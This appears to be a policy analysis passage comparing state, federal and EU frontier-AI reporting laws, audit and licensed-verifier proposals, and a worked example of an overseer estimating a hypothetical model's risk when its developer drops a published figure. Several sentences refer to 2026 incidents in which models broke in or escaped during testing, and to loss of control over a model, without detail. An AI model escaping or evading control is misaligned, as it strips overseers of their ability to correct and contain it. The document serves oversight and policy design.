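The final text of New York's law, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), starts the 72-hour reporting deadline once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by large developers. The office may share the summaries about internal models with other government bodies, while California's law expressly allows sharing only of incident and whistleblower reports. New York's office can also require more reporting by rule, and could probably use this power to make developers explain why a figure has disappeared. Before the law took effect, an amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

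Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditors must have suitable experience. California's bill originally required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

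The EU's powers are much stronger. The European Commission can request information, ask for access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

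The EU's Code of Practice is one way to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and other companies may comply by different means. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. The office prefers to settle questions through "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers when these are not enough.

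The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that by October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If the Act does not, the strongest law in the table would miss some of the most serious incidents so far.

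Executive Order 14409 gives the American government no power to compel anyone. It asks developers to share "covered frontier models" before release but, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes, does not define the term. The government decides which models qualify with a classified test of hacking ability.

### Audits, federal laboratories and licensed verifiers

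Brundage and colleagues propose private audits at four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and assess the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 across the frontier industry and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

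Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change. Under this rule, METR's May review would have carried a notice that it did not cover Mythos Preview.

METR's work gives a rough idea of what an audit would cost. Its study at Anthropic took about two and a half staff eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year with overheads, that comes to about $260,000. METR's investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing. An audit with that much staff time and computing would cost about $660,000, and auditing five companies twice a year would cost $6.6 million. That is two-thirds of CAISSI's budget, but tiny compared with what the companies spend on training. An audit covering every risk would cost more, since METR's study at Anthropic concentrated on one.

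The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) deals with a narrower problem. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, though government agencies would still make the final decision. It also wants published criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early.

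Taxpayers would pay for these assessments. The federation admits they would take extra time and money but considers this manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for income rather than on AI companies. Their assessments of a classified standard would presumably remain secret, so the proposal would probably improve the government's own estimates more than anyone else's.

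The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the U.S. House in July, is the most detailed plan for licensed private regulators. Large developers would have to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

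The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not veto the report as Anthropic could have vetoed METR's. The developer would have 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, and fines could reach $1 million a day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use.

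The bill also defines an incident better than California does. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody died or got hurt, so developers would probably have had to report most of the 2026 break-ins.

Scarce expertise is an obstacle to this plan, and the bill allows for it. A very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that has capacity. Verifiers could subcontract specialised tests but would remain responsible for the result. But if qualified firms were slow to appear, the duty to hire one might not start for years.

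Verifiers might also go easy on the companies that hire them, as some financial analysts did when their banks wanted a company's business. The bill tries to prevent this by making verifiers disclose their funding and revoking their licences if models they approved turn out not to be safe enough. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This exception is fair, but it gives verifiers a reason to list every weakness they can think of, which would make serious warnings harder to find.

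A levy like New York's could reduce the conflict of interest if a public body used the money to hire verifiers and assign them to developers. Brundage and colleagues want a separate non-profit, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, to supervise auditors and cancel the accreditation of bad ones. Public bodies can come under political pressure, as CAISSI's pause in publishing showed. Verifiers should therefore be free to publish their conclusions, whoever assigns them.

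### Should developers set the technical standards?

Even a thorough audit can mean little if it checks only whether a company follows its own framework, because the company can pass by promising less. Critics already consider Anthropic's California framework thin. SB 53 lets developers choose the thresholds they use to identify dangerous models, so an auditor could confirm full compliance with a threshold that no model would ever reach.

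Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether the framework itself is good enough. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two verifiers both value the benefits at $200 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $50 trillion. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but if the other puts it at 1%, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and neither could prove the other wrong.

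There is a reasonable case for leaving technical standards to developers, because they see new abilities first and know which tests have become too easy. Britain's hardest hacking test was too easy by the end of its first round, and a test written into law would probably become outdated just as fast. Under SB 53, a state department can recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model but cannot make them. Rigid rules can also lower quality, as Anthropic found when a deadline to test every three months led staff to rush.

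However, a developer that sets its own standard can change it when it becomes inconvenient. A sensible compromise is to let developers choose their methods but not change a measure without notice. The overseer would decide which questions they must answer, such as how much a model helps a novice build a known weapon. A developer that introduced a new test or threshold would report results under both the old and new versions for at least two releases. If Anthropic had done this after rewriting its threshold for new biological weapons in May, readers could have compared its February and August verdicts directly.

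### A routine for making independent estimates

The routine below is an inference from the earnings studies and from the record of AI developers, reviewers and government testers. No law or proposal contains it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

An overseer should first keep a register of every important figure each developer publishes, with its exact definition, its date and an archived copy. With so few leading developers, one careful person could keep it complete.

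Before opening a new system card or risk report, staff should write down their own estimate and a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. They should then read the developer's figure, write a second estimate and record how far they moved. If they nearly always move 90% of the way to the developer's figure, the overseer is making little use of their independent work. At least one assessor should not see the developer's report until the end of the quarter.

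The overseer also needs its own evidence for those estimates, and producing it takes private test questions, computing time and permanent staff. If a model gets about half the questions right, chance alone typically moves its score by 3.5 percentage points on a 200-question test and 1.8 points on an 800-question test. Private questions can leak, so the overseer should use only part of its stock to test each release and replace the questions it has used.

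The overseer can limit how much of the developer's work it repeats by checking only a sample of the published figures. Suppose a developer publishes 50 figures and 10 of them are misleading. If testers pick five at random, they have a 69% chance of including at least one of the 10. Over two releases with the same problem, the chance rises to about 90%. Testers should always check the few figures that would change a decision and choose the rest at random, so that the developer can't predict them.

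Wider access also creates security risks. If each outside organisation with a copy of a model has a 1% chance of losing it to thieves each year, giving copies to five organisations adds almost 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft. An overseer rarely needs its own copy, because its staff can work at the developer's offices. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking and copying by their yearly auditors. Testers also need strict limits on their own experiments, since the British institute's tests affected real people.

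The overseer should regularly score its past estimates against actual results. If it has made 20 estimates with 80% ranges, about 16 of the ranges should contain the result. If only 10 do, that is unlikely to be luck, and future ranges should be wider. If most results were higher than estimated, future estimates should start higher. This kind of correction produced much of CAME's improvement in quarters without guidance.

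Finally, the overseer should decide in advance how to respond when information is missing or changes. Officials will find it easier to question a developer's verdict if a rule already requires it.

| What happens | Response agreed in advance |
| --- | --- |
| A report is more than ten working days late | Ask for a date, and publish an estimate without it |
| A figure disappears | Ask for the result and the reason, and run a private test within three weeks |
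| A definition changes | Ask for results under both versions, and mark which earlier verdicts are no longer comparable |
| Outside access ends | List every estimate that relied on it, and widen the ranges each month |
| An old incident comes to light | Reopen every verdict issued since it happened |

These responses should apply equally to companies that never published the figure. Otherwise a developer could avoid questions by publishing as little as possible from the start. The overseer should publish the rules and date any changes to them, because it may also be tempted to relax a rule that has become inconvenient.

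### A quarter in which a figure disappears

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is about to release Heron 2. The company has always published its models' scores on a test of troubleshooting biology experiments, and Heron scored 61%. A government overseer has its own private version of the test, on which Heron scored 57% without filters. The overseer has decided to recommend stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80% on the private test.

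In the first week, the overseer's staff estimate that Heron 2 would score 70% without filters, with an 80% chance that the score would fall between 60% and 80%. They therefore put the chance that it exceeds their limit at 10%. If the developer publishes a score as usual, and such scores typically predict the private result to within 4 points, combining the two estimates should narrow the 80% range from 20 points to about 9.

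The system card comes out in the third week. It describes Heron 2 as below the developer's threshold for novel weapons but gives no troubleshooting score. The register shows the gap the same day, and the overseer writes to the developer with a deadline of ten working days.

The omission is weak evidence that Heron 2 is above the limit. If developers omit a figure 10% of the time when the result is ordinary and 40% of the time when it is alarming, the omission raises that chance from 10% to 31%. That is a good reason to test the model quickly, but not to accuse anyone of hiding something.

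The testers have only the public version of Heron 2, whose filters refuse 130 of the 200 private questions. It answers 49 of the other 70 correctly. This 70% may be misleading, because the filters probably block the most dangerous questions, which may also be harder. So the testers use harmless biology questions, on which Heron 2 beats the best open-weight model by 9 points. That model scored 68% on the private test with its safeguards removed. If Heron 2 has the same lead there, it would score about 77%, so the testers revise their estimate to 77%, with a range from 68 to 86%.

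In the fifth week the developer replies that it dropped the test because it had become too easy, and confidentially reports a score of 88%. The explanation is plausible, but the score is still alarming. The developer's score for Heron was 4 points higher than the overseer's, so the testers expect about 84% on their own test. They give this figure three-quarters of the weight because it should be more precise than their own estimate. The combined estimate is 82%, with a range from 78 to 87%.

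This is above the limit, so the overseer recommends stronger safeguards. In its briefing, it gives the range, discloses that an unpublished company figure accounts for three-quarters of the weight, and sets a date for reviewing the estimate. The developer's verdict may still be correct, since its threshold concerns replacing a rare expert rather than reaching a test score. But an official who had read only the system card would have seen "below threshold" and no reason to ask further questions.

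An overseer with the European Commission's powers could now request the model without filters. Suppose it does, and Heron 2 scores 83%. An overseer under California's law would have to rely on the 82%. If the developer had not replied at all, an American overseer would have had only 77% and a wide range, while the Commission could have fined the company for refusing.

At the end of the quarter, the staff score their estimates. The first was 13 points too low, and the result fell outside its range. The second was 6 points too low, but its range included the result. The staff record both errors and note that the developer's private figure, once adjusted, was only 1 point too high. If their estimates for the next few models are also too low, they will start from a higher estimate.
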